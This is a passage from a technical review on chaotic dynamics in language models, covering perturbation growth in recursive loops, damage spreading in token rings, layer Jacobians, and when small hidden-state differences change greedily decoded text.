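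For text, the curve may have no straight stretch, because the distance tends to jump at the first differing token. Jaca and colleagues saw this in about 90% of their pairs, and before the jump the distance stayed small or even shrank. They fitted the curve from the first generated token to just before saturation. If the distance is 0.001 for 50 tokens and 0.5 at the next, the average growth rate over the 51 tokens is 0.12, although the distance did not grow during the first 50. If the jump came after 100 tokens, the rate would be about half as large. Such a slope mainly reflects how long the runs took to diverge, so Jaca and colleagues also report the first-divergence time.

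Their use of half-precision arithmetic also limited the size of the initial change. In half precision, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are spaced about 0.0005 apart, and rounding removes a change with a smaller effect on the hidden states. A much larger change alters the first generated token. Their perturbations ranged from 0.00025 to 0.0005 in length, which made it hard to test whether the slope depends on the starting size.

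*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses many runs from the same starting text instead of a pair. It converts the text of each run at step t into an embedding and computes the covariance matrix of these embeddings. The matrix's eigenvalues μ_k are the variances along the main axes of the cloud of runs. Comparing them at two times gives

λ_k = ln(μ_k(t₂)/μ_k(t₁)) / (2(t₂ − t₁)).

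The denominator includes a 2 because a variance is a squared distance. *Perturbation Dose Responses* calls the result "Lyapunov-like". The "-like" is appropriate because the runs start from the same text and separate through random sampling, so the result can be positive even if small changes in the starting text have no lasting effect.

### What each distance can hide

Any fitted slope also depends on the distance. Jaca and colleagues compared several, including these four.

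| Distance | How to compute it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | One minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors | A difference in the vectors' lengths |
| Dynamic time warping | Pair the points of two runs in order, with repeats allowed, and add up the distances in the cheapest pairing | A delay, such as an extra sentence in one run |
| Discrete Fréchet | Consider the same pairings, but minimize the largest distance in a pairing instead of the sum | Everything except the worst point |
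| Hausdorff | Find each point's nearest neighbour in the other run and take the largest of these distances | Order: a run and its exact reversal are at distance zero |

Cosine distance also doubles the measured exponent when angles are small. For a small angle θ, cosine distance is about θ²/2, so an angle that grows with exponent λ produces a cosine distance that grows with exponent 2λ. Cosine and Euclidean distances usually lead to the same conclusion about whether two runs separate, but their slopes are comparable only after dividing the cosine slope by two.

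Dynamic time warping adds up distances, so it increases with the length of the compared passages even when the runs stay equally far apart. A sliding window of fixed length prevents this but smooths the curve. With an average over 16 tokens, an abrupt change takes 16 steps to have its full effect and can look like steady growth. In the plots of Jaca and colleagues, the same pair of runs separates gradually by some measures and in a single step by others.

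Counting differing tokens avoids these geometric choices but misses any difference that leaves the tokens unchanged. Jones found 65 settings at which the soft-token loop's most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while its state moved chaotically. At one of these settings, the exponent was 0.091 per step, but the number of tokens that differed between two nearby runs would probably have stayed at zero.

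### Damage under common random numbers

Counting differing tokens is more useful when the loop samples at random. The experimenter changes one token in one of two identical copies of the text, runs both copies with the same random numbers, and counts the number of positions, d_t, at which they differ after t rounds. The slope of ln d_t against t, measured before the differences spread through the whole text, is the growth rate of the number of differing positions.

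Physicists often test the method on the Domany–Kinzel automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. As *The Damage Spreading Method in Monte Carlo Simulations* (2008) defines it, each cell's next value depends on its two neighbours. If both are 0, the cell becomes 0. If exactly one is 1, it becomes 1 with probability p₁, and if both are 1, with probability p₂. The row either freezes or stays active, depending on p₁ and p₂.

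For p₂ = 0, damage follows an exact rule, which *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* credits to Kohring and Schreckenberg. A cell becomes 1 when its two neighbours differ and its random number u is below p₁. The twin follows the same rule with the same u. Damage to one neighbour changes whether the two neighbours differ, while damage to both does not. A cell therefore becomes damaged when exactly one of its neighbours is damaged and u < p₁. This is the automaton's own rule with damaged cells in place of 1s, so anyone who knows the random numbers can predict every damaged cell.

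Common random numbers are only one way to link two random runs, and the amount of damage depends on the link. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% in one run and 30%, 30% and 40% in the other. A shared random number between 0.3 and 0.4 then picks A in the first run and B in the second, and one between 0.6 and 0.7 picks B in the first and C in the second, so the tokens differ 20% of the time. A maximal coupling, which draws the two tokens jointly so that they agree as often as possible, reduces this to 10% without changing either run's own probabilities. Hinrichsen, Weitz and Domany, in *An Objective Definition of Damage Spreading*, therefore sort systems into three classes that don't depend on the experimenter's choice of link: damage spreads under every permissible link, under none, or under some but not others.

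A link also has to assign random numbers to positions, which is difficult if the two runs have different lengths. In one of Jones's experiments with reasoning models, the random numbers were tied to the step count, so if one run finished its reasoning earlier than the other, the two used different random numbers for their answers.

### A ring of resampled tokens

A text of fixed length avoids this problem. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged N tokens in a ring and used a language model to replace them repeatedly. In each sweep, the program visits every position once in random order and draws a new token from the model's distribution, given the r tokens on each side. A version for ordinary models, which predict from left to right, uses only the r tokens before the position. The program adds no outside text after the start.

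Two rings start with one token different, use the same random numbers, and visit positions in the same order. The exponent λ_ca is the growth rate per sweep of the damage, which is the number of positions where the rings differ. Vera Zúñiga also divides the final damage by the damage between two rings that use independent random numbers. A ratio of 0 means the rings have become identical, and a ratio of 1 means they agree no more often than independent rings.

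In this design, the difference between two identical rings stays exactly zero. If two positions have identical windows, the model gives them identical distributions, and the same random number selects the same token. Any later difference must therefore come from the token that the experimenter changed.

Before turning to language models, Vera Zúñiga checked the program on the Domany–Kinzel automaton with p₂ = 0. It predicted every damaged cell correctly for six values of p₁, on rings of 4,096 cells over 1,500 steps, with three random seeds each. A control with p₂ = 0.5, where the exact rule doesn't hold, produced 16 mismatches. These results are strong evidence that the program handles windows and shared random numbers correctly. They don't test sequential updating, because the automaton updates all its cells at once, whereas the token ring updates them one after another. In a second test,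 on simple deterministic automata, the method separated orderly rules from the rest but could not distinguish chaotic rules from borderline ones.

Vera Zúñiga also measured how strongly each token in the window affects the next token drawn. With r = 2, averaged over six stages of training, the probability that changing a token altered the new one was 0.82 for the nearest token and 0.58 for the one beyond it. One damaged token therefore damages about 1.4 others. This number corresponds to K/2 in a random Boolean network, and damage tends to grow when it is above 1. With the vocabulary restricted to a small set of related tokens, the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.06, which sum to less than 1, and the damage moved around without growing. But this kind of calculation failed to predict the exponent across 33 versions of a model with some components disabled.

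### A phase transition that came from the probe

At low temperatures the damage healed, but above a sharp threshold between 0.434 and 0.439 it survived. This change looked like a phase transition. Two exponents, one for the survival of damage and one for its density, matched those of directed percolation, a standard model for processes that spread in one direction and can die out, such as water seeping down through porous rock.

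The match is limited evidence about the language model, because the exponents would be expected even if the ring contained no language. Grassberger conjectured in *Are Damage Spreading Transitions Generically in the Universality Class of Directed Percolation?* that damage-spreading transitions generally have these exponents. *On Damage Spreading Transitions* derives the same structure for the Domany–Kinzel automaton when both copies share their random numbers. Grassberger also warns against treating phases of damage as phases of the automaton itself, because damage can be set up in more than one way.

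Vera Zúñiga traced the transition to the newline token after four months of mistaking properties of the probe for properties of the model. At a temperature of 0.02, newlines filled 81 of the ring's 96 positions, and at the supposed critical temperature they filled about half. Near zero temperature, sampling almost always picks the most likely token. Repeatedly picking that token with Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, led to the newline from 18 of 24 random starts. Once a window contains only newlines, the next token is another newline, so a changed token soon disappears from both rings.

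Small changes to the probe removed most of the collapse. Putting a beginning-of-text marker before the window cut the frozen share of the ring from 74% to 24%. The collapse also largely disappeared when the window grew from two tokens to three. Two masked language models, which are trained to fill gaps in text and so are naturally suited to this task, showed no transition. Their surviving damage never fell below 0.547, even at a temperature of 0.02.

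Vera Zúñiga concludes that the probe causes the transition and that the transition carries no information about any language model. The controls support the first claim better than the second. In the same ring, GPT-2 Medium had no such fixed point, and its most common token filled only about 15% of the positions, so whether the ring collapses also depends on the model. But the collapse requires a window of one or two tokens, which nobody uses in practice.

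### Separating the probe from the model

Vera Zúñiga generalizes this into a test that varies the model while holding the loop fixed, then varies the loop while holding the model fixed. A measurement contains information about the model if it changes with the model while the loop stays the same, but describes the loop if it changes only with the loop. The masked-model control doesn't meet this standard because it changes the model and the loop at once, but the added marker and the wider window do.

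The speed at which damage spreads around the token ring mainly reflects the probe's window and visiting order. A changed token can directly affect only the positions whose windows include it. With r = 2, the damage had travelled 24 positions after eight sweeps, more than the 16 that simultaneous updates would allow, because it can pass through several positions during one sweep. The width of the damage front was the same at every stage of training. The way λ_ca changes with r also comes from the probe, as it was the same across 19 models. In other systems the speed can be informative, and Liu, Christensen and colleagues measured it in a random cellular automaton to study how information spreads.

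Training, by contrast, changed λ_ca while the ring stayed the same. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of training, and Vera Zúñiga measured λ_ca in these copies on rings of 48 tokens.

| Training step | λ_ca per sweep |
|---|---|
| 256 | −0.019 |
| 512 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.192 |
| 2,000 | 0.156 |
| 8,000 | 0.170 |
| 143,000 | 0.179 |

Before the crossing, the sign of the exponent varied between random seeds, so the negative value at step 256 is not clearly different from zero. After the crossing, all 48 runs, on rings of two sizes, had positive exponents. At an exponent of 0.179 per sweep, damage doubles about every four sweeps and would fill 48 positions in roughly 22 sweeps.

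The exponent follows the variety of tokens in the ring more closely than it follows the model's quality. Its rank correlation with token variety is 0.77, and in later training it stayed near 0.18 while the model's prediction error fell from 2.32 to 0.89 bits per byte of text. The model from step 256, run at a temperature of 0.9, had about 22 different tokens in its ring and an exponent of 0.187. The fully trained model at a temperature of 0.5 had about 27 and an exponent of 0.183. A higher temperature had much the same effect on the exponent as hundreds of times more training. The zero crossing may largely mark the point at which the ring, at its given temperature, stops filling up with a few common tokens.

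λ_ca also failed to rank different models. Across ten models from six families, it varied by only 0.051, whereas changing the window and temperature alone moved it between 0.122 and 0.804. Repeating the measurement with other random seeds produced an almost unrelated order, with a stability of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same order. The share of the ring held by its most common token did much better. Its ranking had a stability of 0.85 across seeds, and rankings from different windows and temperatures correlated at 0.75. Vera Zúñiga puts the range of λ_ca during training at about seven times its variation between models, but the values in the table give a factor of only about four.

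When Vera Zúñiga replaced common random numbers with a maximal coupling, the exponents fell by 0.036 to 0.087, but the order of the training stages did not change. Comparisons between exponents measured with the same coupling therefore seem safe, at least for the one window size, temperature and model family tested. Any report of an exponent's absolute value has to state which coupling was used.

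### Retracted results

Vera Zúñiga withdrew four conclusions during the project. One relied on a calibration with 512 positions and 200 sweeps, although the language-model rings had 96 positions and ran for 40 sweeps. Another treated rings as independent when they shared one visiting order, which made the error bars about eight times too small and reversed the result. A third came from a fitting procedure that shrank the range of data it had to match. The fourth relied on a test that could not distinguish between the competing hypotheses, even on a system where the answer was known.

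In about one visiting order in three, the damage disappears before the changed token can affect any other. The growth rate is undefined in these runs, and counting it as zero distorts the average. Vera Zúñiga now leaves them out, so λ_ca describes only damage that has begun to spread and needs to be read alongside the share of runs in which damage spreads.

The safeguards that Vera Zúñiga added did not catch every error. In one analysis, 24 identical values appeared to have a correlation of 0.83 with the growth rate because the ranking program ranked tied values by their order in the list. Fixing this error changed five results but none of the conclusions.

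### How far the ring resembles ordinary use

Ordinary generation never revises a token it has written, unlike the ring, which redraws every token in every sweep. Vera Zúñiga changed one token during ordinary generation in three Pythia models, and the damage persisted in all 32 trials with each model. The stated explanation is that the program never redraws the changed token. If the damage count includes that token, the damage had to persist, so the trials don't show whether the later text changed.

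Healing and λ_ca therefore have no direct counterpart in a chatbot's reply. A loop that rewrites a whole text is somewhat closer to the ring because it can replace any token, but the model reads the entire text instead of a few neighbouring tokens.

The results also come from a single source, Vera Zúñiga, an independent researcher in Chile. Vera Zúñiga has published the code and data, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication. Jones cites the study without repeating its measurements. The start and end values agree in two other model families, but the zero crossing can't yet be fully replicated in another family because, according to Vera Zúñiga, only Pythia has public copies from the part of training when the crossing occurs.

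## How a difference grows and shrinks inside one pass through the network

Each step of a loop contains at least one pass through the network, in which a difference in the embeddings goes through a few dozen layers before it can affect a token. Most current models build every layer, or block, in the same way. If X holds the hidden states, with one row x of D numbers per token, then

X′ = X + Attention(Norm(X)),
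X″ = X′ + FeedForward(Norm(X′)).

When a small difference δ enters one of these parts, a difference of about Jδ comes out, where J is that part's Jacobian.

### The worst direction and a random one

The spectral norm of J, which this report has so far called its norm, is the largest factor by which J lengthens any difference. The average expansion is ‖J‖²_F/D, where ‖J‖²_F is the sum of the squares of J's entries. It is the mean squared stretch of a random difference, although Jaca and colleagues describe it as the average stretch, so a value of 4 means a typical stretch of 2.

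Suppose J turns (x, y) into (3y, 0.1x). Its spectral norm is 3, because (0, 1) becomes (3, 0). Its average expansion is (3² + 0.1²)/2, or about 4.5, which gives a typical stretch of √4.5, or about 2.1. Both measures indicate growth, but applying J twice turns (x, y) into (0.3x, 0.3y). The second step shrinks what the first one stretched, as in the earlier example of alternating steps.

The spectral norm can also be large when the average expansion is below 1. If J stretches one of 1,536 directions thirtyfold and halves the rest, its spectral norm is 30 and its average expansion is 0.84. A random difference will usually shrink, even though a difference along the stretched direction grows thirtyfold.

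### Normalization

RMS normalization divides each token's state by its root mean square, S = ‖x‖/√D, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Its Jacobian is

J = (1/S) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the radial part of a difference, which is the part that points along x, and 1/S rescales the rest. For x = (3, 4), S is 3.54. The difference (0.3, 0.4) points along x and disappears, while (−0.4, 0.3) is perpendicular to x and shrinks from length 0.5 to 0.14.

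Jaca and colleagues compare this with the folding that keeps chaotic systems bounded. However, normalization changes only the lengths of states, so the angle between two states stays the same. In the example, the perpendicular difference is 10% of the state's length both before and after normalization. If S is below 1, normalization enlarges perpendicular differences. Real models also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, which can change the angle.

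### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer treats each token separately. In many current models it computes

FeedForward(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)).

Two matrices turn x into longer lists. One list goes through a smooth function, SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), and acts as a set of gates that multiply the other list entry by entry, which is what ⊙ stands for. W_down then reduces the result to D numbers. By the product rule,

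J = W_down · [diag(s) · W_up + diag(d) · W_gate],

where s lists the gate values, d lists the entries of W_up x times the slopes of the gates, and diag puts a list on the diagonal of a matrix. The first term is the effect of a changed list behind unchanged gates, and the second is the effect of changed gates. Because s and d depend on x, the layer may lengthen a difference in one token's state and shorten the same difference in another's.

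Jaca and colleagues computed this Jacobian for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per state. Its spectral norm was above 1 in every layer, and its average expansion was above 1 in all but the first few. Both increased towards the last layers. They predicted the average expansion fairly well using only the sizes of the three weight matrices and the mean squares of s and d. The prediction was least accurate in the second and third layers, where a few tokens with differences close to the most stretched direction raised the average.

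### Attention

A single attention head computes Y = A X W_V W_O. Row i of A contains the weights with which token i averages information from itself and earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. A small difference in X has two effects:

δY = (δA) X W_V W_O + A (δX) W_V W_O.

The first term comes from changed attention weights, and the second comes from mixing changed values with the old weights. Suppose a token gives equal weight to two values, 10 and −10, so the output is 0. If a difference raises the first score by 0.1, the weights become 52.5% and 47.5% and the output rises to 0.5, although neither value has changed. If the first value rises by 0.1 instead, the output rises by only 0.05.

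Apart from any stretching by W_V W_O, the second term cannot stretch differences at a single token, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. It can stretch the difference across the whole sequence, although Jaca and colleagues say it can only mix differences. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first one, they copy a difference in its value to 100 positions, and the total length of the difference grows tenfold.

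For their main measurement of attention, they estimated the spectral norm for the whole sequence. It was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. They attribute this scaling to the way attention scores multiply one token's state by another's. Copying alone could produce the same scaling, so we can't tell from the measurement which term causes the growth. They do show that the first term was nonzero. It is zero only when one token gets all the weight, and the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum.

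### The residual connection

The residual connection adds the input of attention or the feed-forward layer to its output, so the Jacobian becomes I + J, where J now includes the normalization. The squared length of the new difference is

‖δ + Jδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2 δ·Jδ.

If J halves every difference and reverses its direction, the sum is half as long as δ, but if J halves it and turns it by a right angle, the sum is 12% longer than δ. Over random directions, the mean squared stretch is 1 + ‖J‖²_F/D + 2·tr(J)/D, where tr(J) is the sum of the diagonal entries of J. The connection therefore reduces differences on average only if tr(J) is sufficiently negative. Jaca and colleagues say in their abstract that residual connections counteract expansion, but their calculations don't establish this. Their explanation that the connection preserves differences, including the radial part that normalization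 removes, is more convincing.

The states can also get longer as each layer adds its output. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, measured this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with 40 layers. The logarithm of the length rose by about 0.27 per layer up to layer 9 and by 0.075 per layer after that, so the length grew nearly a hundredfold overall. The original embedding made up only 0.0009% of the final state. A difference could therefore grow almost a hundredfold in that model without becoming any larger relative to the states.

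### What happens over all the layers

To see how the parts work together, Jaca and colleagues placed several starting points close to one token's embedding and tracked the differences between them through the whole model. The differences grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about level through the middle, and shrank in the last layers. They suggest that the middle layers mix information from the context and that the last layers commit the model to a next token, but they didn't test this. They report the same qualitative results for Phi-4-mini-instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, but give no figures for it.

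On the plateau, the size of the difference was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the initial difference therefore doubled the later one, as the Jacobians predict. This is good evidence that derivatives describe the network well at this scale, but it isn't evidence of chaos, because any smooth function responds proportionally to small enough changes, whether it stretches or shrinks them. Rounding breaks the proportionality when the differences are very small. For a perturbation of 10⁻¹⁰, *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports nearly the same growth in all directions, including those that the Jacobian stretches by very different amounts.

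The measurements of single parts don't predict this profile. Feed-forward layers stretched differences most near the end of the network, where the total difference shrank. One reason may be that Jaca and colleagues measured each part separately, so the feed-forward figures leave out the preceding division by S. If states get longer with depth, this division weakens the later layers' effect on a difference. The direction of the difference also matters, because a layer strongly stretches only differences along its most sensitive directions.

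In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobians of whole blocks in three models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 input directions that the next layer stretches most, and found no more overlap than expected by chance. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms therefore greatly overestimates the total growth. Farid found that training Pythia models makes each layer stretch differences more, but makes the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned. In OLMo 3 7B, however, Fernando and Guitchounts found that training slightly increased the overlap, so the effect of training on alignment may depend on the model or the measure.

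They also multiplied the Jacobians of all layers and calculated the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent input directions that account for most of the response.

| Model | Numbers per state | Effective rank over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 4,096 | about 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 4,096 | about 326 |

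Two differences of the same size can have very different effects, depending on how much of each lies along the few directions in which differences grow most. The effective rank measures only relative growth across directions, so it doesn't show whether differences along the other directions shrink or just grow less.

Fernando and Guitchounts trace this bottleneck to non-normality, which means that the inputs a matrix stretches and the resulting outputs point in different directions. For example, the earlier matrix that turns (x, y) into (3y, 0.1x) can triple a difference in a single step, even though its eigenvalues have a magnitude of only 0.55. When the researchers removed the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

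Their calculation gives every block a context of one token, so the attention weight is always 1. This removes the term for changes in attention weight, which Jaca and colleagues consider most important for chaos, but keeps the feed-forward layer, normalization and the path for changed values. The two studies also disagree about the last layers. In Llama, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1 in the middle layers, and the eigenvalues spread out again near the end. Jaca and colleagues describe their own profile as parallel to this one, although the differences in their study shrink in the last layers.

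### Quasi-Lyapunov exponents and reasoning

Li and colleagues define an exponent for the layers from m to n,

λ = (1/(n − m)) · ln(‖δ_n‖/‖δ_m‖),

in the limit of a very small difference δ_m. They call it a quasi-Lyapunov exponent because a network has a limited number of layers and each applies a different function. In their experiment they gave the model the sentence "Cats are animals" and changed one number in one token's state, by 0.01 or by 1%, before layers 10, 20, 30 and 39. For each number in the next layer's output, they then took the logarithm of its change divided by the original change. Most of these values were negative in shallow layers, and in deep layers many were positive.

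This doesn't necessarily contradict the late shrinkage that Jaca and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues look at single numbers instead of the length of the whole difference. Suppose a change of 0.01 in one number leads to a change of 0.001 in each of the 5,120 numbers of the next state. Every number counts as convergent, but the whole difference has become about seven times as long. A test on one short sentence also can't establish a general pattern for shallow and deep layers.

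They claim more broadly that the ability to reason arises from a chaotic process of extracting information from the model's parameters. They point out that each layer's output determines how the next layer uses its weights. But this is true of any network with nonlinear layers, including those that can't reason.

Li and colleagues support this with an experiment on 11,528 multiple-choice questions from CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark that covers 67 subjects. They set the 5% of numbers closest to zero in each layer's output to zero, and accuracy fell by more than 20%. The drop is surprisingly large because, if the numbers followed a normal distribution, the smallest 5% would account for less than 1% of a state's length.

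But the intervention changes every layer, so the experiment compares the model with a damaged version instead of comparing two slightly different starts. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the differences grew exponentially, and Li and colleagues didn't compare the intervention with random noise of the same size. Many CMMLU questions test knowledge at least as much as reasoning. If chaos supports reasoning, models with larger exponents should reason better when other things are equal, or damping the growth should harm reasoning more than recall. Li and colleagues tested neither prediction, so their result is evidence that one model is fragile, but it is little evidence of how the model reasons.

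### Upper limits on growth

A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between its inputs. The Jacobian of the softmax is diag(a) − aaᵀ, where a is the list of probabilities. Its spectral norm is never above 1/2, so the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. The norm reaches 1/2 when two tokens each have probability 1/2.

Attention as a whole has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih showed in a 2021 paper that Jaca and colleagues cite. Each score contains a product of two states. If all states become ten times longer, the same small difference changes the scores ten times as much. The resulting change in the weights then multiplies values that are also ten times larger, so the effect can grow a hundredfold if the weights stay spread out.

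Normalization prevents this by limiting the length of the states that attention receives. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, quote a bound by Castin and colleagues for tokens of length at most r. With N tokens and a single head, it is

‖J‖ ≤ √3 · ‖W_O‖ · ‖W_V‖ · √(q²r⁴(4N + 1) + N),

where q is the spectral norm of the matrix that produces the attention scores. If q, r and the norms of W_O and W_V are all 1, the limit for 1,000 tokens is about 122. The actual growth can be far smaller. Tomihari and Karakida found that in an untrained attention layer followed by normalization, the spectral norm hardly changed with the number of tokens. The bound rules out unlimited growth in one pass, but it is too high to predict whether a typical difference will grow at all.

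### Order and chaos in random networks

For networks with random weights, theory can locate the boundary between growth and decay. Farid summarizes the work of Poole and colleagues and of Schoenholz and colleagues, who in 2016 studied very wide, fully connected networks. They used mean-field theory, which replaces the many individual weights by their averages. Two nearly identical inputs have a correlation just below 1, and each layer multiplies the remaining gap by

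χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√Q · G)²].

Here σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, Q is the squared size at which signals settle, and E is the average over G, a standard normal random number. From layer to layer, the inputs become more alike if χ is below 1, called order in this theory, and move apart if χ is above 1, called chaos. With χ = 1.1, the gap grows by 10% per layer. This gap is proportional to the square of the angle between the two signals, so over 50 layers the angle becomes about eleven times larger, as long as it remains small. Schoenholz and colleagues found that signals travel furthest near χ = 1 and that very deep networks can be trained only close to this boundary.

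The theory describes a network before training, so it is less informative about a trained language model. Residual connections also make the boundary less sharp, because they can replace exponential growth or decay with slower polynomial change. The theory of random weights doesn't predict the drop in OLMo's effective rank from about 326 to 42.

### Whether growth across layers is chaos

Growth inside a single pass isn't chaos in the strict sense, which requires applying one rule indefinitely. Farid notes that transformers have between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so there is no long run over which an orbit could settle, repeat or wander. A positive exponent across the layers doesn't establish chaos, since ten layers that double their input also have one.

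Even so, researchers can measure growth over a fixed number of layers by multiplying the layers' Jacobians, just as they do for the steps of a loop. Storm and colleagues, whose results Farid reports, computed the resulting finite-time exponent for trained fully connected classifiers. They found that inputs with large exponents form ridges along the boundaries between classes, where a small change to the input can alter the classifier's decision.

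Repeated use weakens the objection further, because the network as a whole applies the same function in every pass. If a loop feeds back a continuous vector, the Jacobian of the whole pass is one factor in the product that defines the loop's Lyapunov exponent. A looped transformer repeats even the individual block. But strong growth in one pass isn't enough for lasting growth. The resulting difference must again lie partly along the few directions that the next pass amplifies. Otherwise, the loop can shrink it, as in the two-dimensional example.

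## How a hidden difference changes the text

Under greedy decoding, two runs with slightly different inputs can have different hidden states at every step and still produce identical text. The texts diverge at the first position where the difference is large enough to change which token is most probable.

### When another token takes the lead

Suppose that after "The train arrived", the two leading candidates are "at" with a logit of 14.2 and "in" with 14.0. A perturbation that raises both logits by 0.5 doesn't change the choice. One that lowers "at" by 0.08 and raises "in" by 0.08 shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.04, but the text stays the same. A perturbation twice as large lowers "at" to 14.04 and raises "in" to 14.16, so the twin writes "in".

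Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the condition for a whole vocabulary. Let z(v) be the logit of token v in the first run, v₁ the leading token, and Δz(v) the change in v's logit from the first run to the twin. Leaving exact ties aside, the twin chooses a different token if and only if some v satisfies

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v).

The right side is the gap between the leader's logit and v's, and the left side is how much the change narrows that gap. If no logit changes by more than q, the leader stays ahead whenever the gap exceeds 2q, because its logit can fall by at most q and v's can rise by at most q. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) uses this argument to set a safety margin.

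Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens at the point where paired runs first diverged. They ran Qwen3-0.6B greedily on 150 prompts, for up to 128 tokens, and compared runs that differed only in how the graphics processor grouped its calculations, which changes the rounding. All 296 first divergences, pooled over three such changes, occurred at gaps of 0.375 or less, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12. Gaps this small often did not lead to divergence. They occurred at about 11% of positions, or about 14 times in an average answer, yet between 31% and 40% of the pairs never diverged.

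When a small difference changes a token, the new token is usually one of the model's top few candidates. *MarginGate* (2026) varied the number of texts that a model processed together and found that, for two instruction-tuned models, every swap stayed within the top three. But in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of the swaps involved a token ranked below the top 50. Describing a swap as a choice between two candidates may therefore be too simple for reasoning models of this kind.

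Once the two runs produce different tokens, their inputs differ by the full distance between two token embeddings, which is far larger than the original perturbation. Every later position can attend to the changed token, so the texts can diverge further even when the top two candidates for the next token don't have close scores. For example, "The train arrived at" may continue with "the station", and "The train arrived in" with "Vienna".

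The perturbation can't compound from token to token until the two texts differ. Until then, generating the text is equivalent to a single pass over the same text with a slightly altered prompt. Attention in each layer reads states computed by the layer below, so in a model with 28 layers the perturbation goes through at most 28 layers, whether it reaches the tenth generated token or the thousandth. Its effect may still vary from token to token.

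### How long twins agree

The simplest model of first-divergence time assumes that agreeing twins have the same small probability p of parting at every token. The share of pairs that still agree after n tokens is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

With p = 0.001, about 37% of pairs still agree after 1,000 tokens, and half have parted after 693.

A constant rate is unrealistic because gaps vary along the text. The risk is almost zero at most positions but high at near ties. The effect of the perturbation also varies, and some prompts lead to more near ties than others. In one comparison by Khan and Kumar R, 41% of pairs diverged on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 81% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The gap was 0.25 or less at 5.6% of positions in the arithmetic answers and 10.2% in the science answers.

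Even if each pair diverges at a constant rate, the overall rate in a mixture of pairs with different rates falls over time, because the pairs most likely to diverge tend to do so early. Suppose half the pairs have p = 0.01 and the other half p = 0.0001. After 1,000 tokens, about 45% of all pairs still agree, nearly all of them from the second half. If every pair had the average of the two rates, only 0.6% would still agree.

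The rate at which pairs of outputs diverge can rise or fall as the text gets longer. In the same comparison by Khan and Kumar R, 32% of pairs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128, which implies about 6 divergences per 1,000 tokens of matching text at first and 8 later. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 GSM8K problems in two 16-bit number formats. Of the 100 pairs of outputs, 33 diverged within the first 51 tokens, 15 in the next 50, and 11 after that. The rate fell from about 8 per 1,000 tokens to 5, and then to 2 or less, though some answers probably ended before the 256-token limit. The average position of divergence hides these changes and leaves out pairs that never diverge, so the share of pairs still matching at each position is more informative.

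### Embedding noise in a small reasoning model

Jaca and colleagues created their twins by adding noise of length 0.00035 or 0.0004 to the embeddings. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B long, open-ended prompts, such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel.

In about 90% of the pairs, every token matched until the first different one, where the distance jumped. An exponential curve fits such a jump poorly, so Jaca and colleagues use the distribution of first-divergence times to measure chaos, with earlier divergence indicating more chaos. They compare this measure to the Lyapunov time, the time a chaotic system takes to multiply a small difference by e (about 2.7).

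The separation looked smoother when measured with sentence embeddings instead of hidden states. A sentence embedding summarizes a whole sentence, so a single different token changes only part of what it represents. The smoother curve is therefore weak evidence that the separation grows gradually.

The noise may also have been too small for their half-precision arithmetic. In an appendix, they write that it has to exceed a rounding floor of about 0.0005, but both lengths they chose are below that. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the floor is the spacing between single numbers from 0.5 to 1, whereas the length of the noise is measured across all the numbers in the prompt. A prompt of 60 tokens has about 92,000 numbers, so noise of length 0.0004 changes each by roughly 0.0000013. An embedding entry near 0.02 would round back to its old value, because half-precision numbers of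 that size are about 0.000015 apart.

Smaller entries can still change, and some of the noise must remain after rounding, since the twins do diverge. But its effective size may depend more on the rounding than on the length the experimenters chose. Repeating the runs in higher precision, with noise of widely different sizes, would show how much this matters.

### Shortening the reach of attention

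Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. Jaca and colleagues therefore limited attention to the most recent w tokens and measured how first-divergence time depended on w, using noise of length 0.0001.

| Window | Result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The twins never part | A token attends only to itself, so the noise can't travel |
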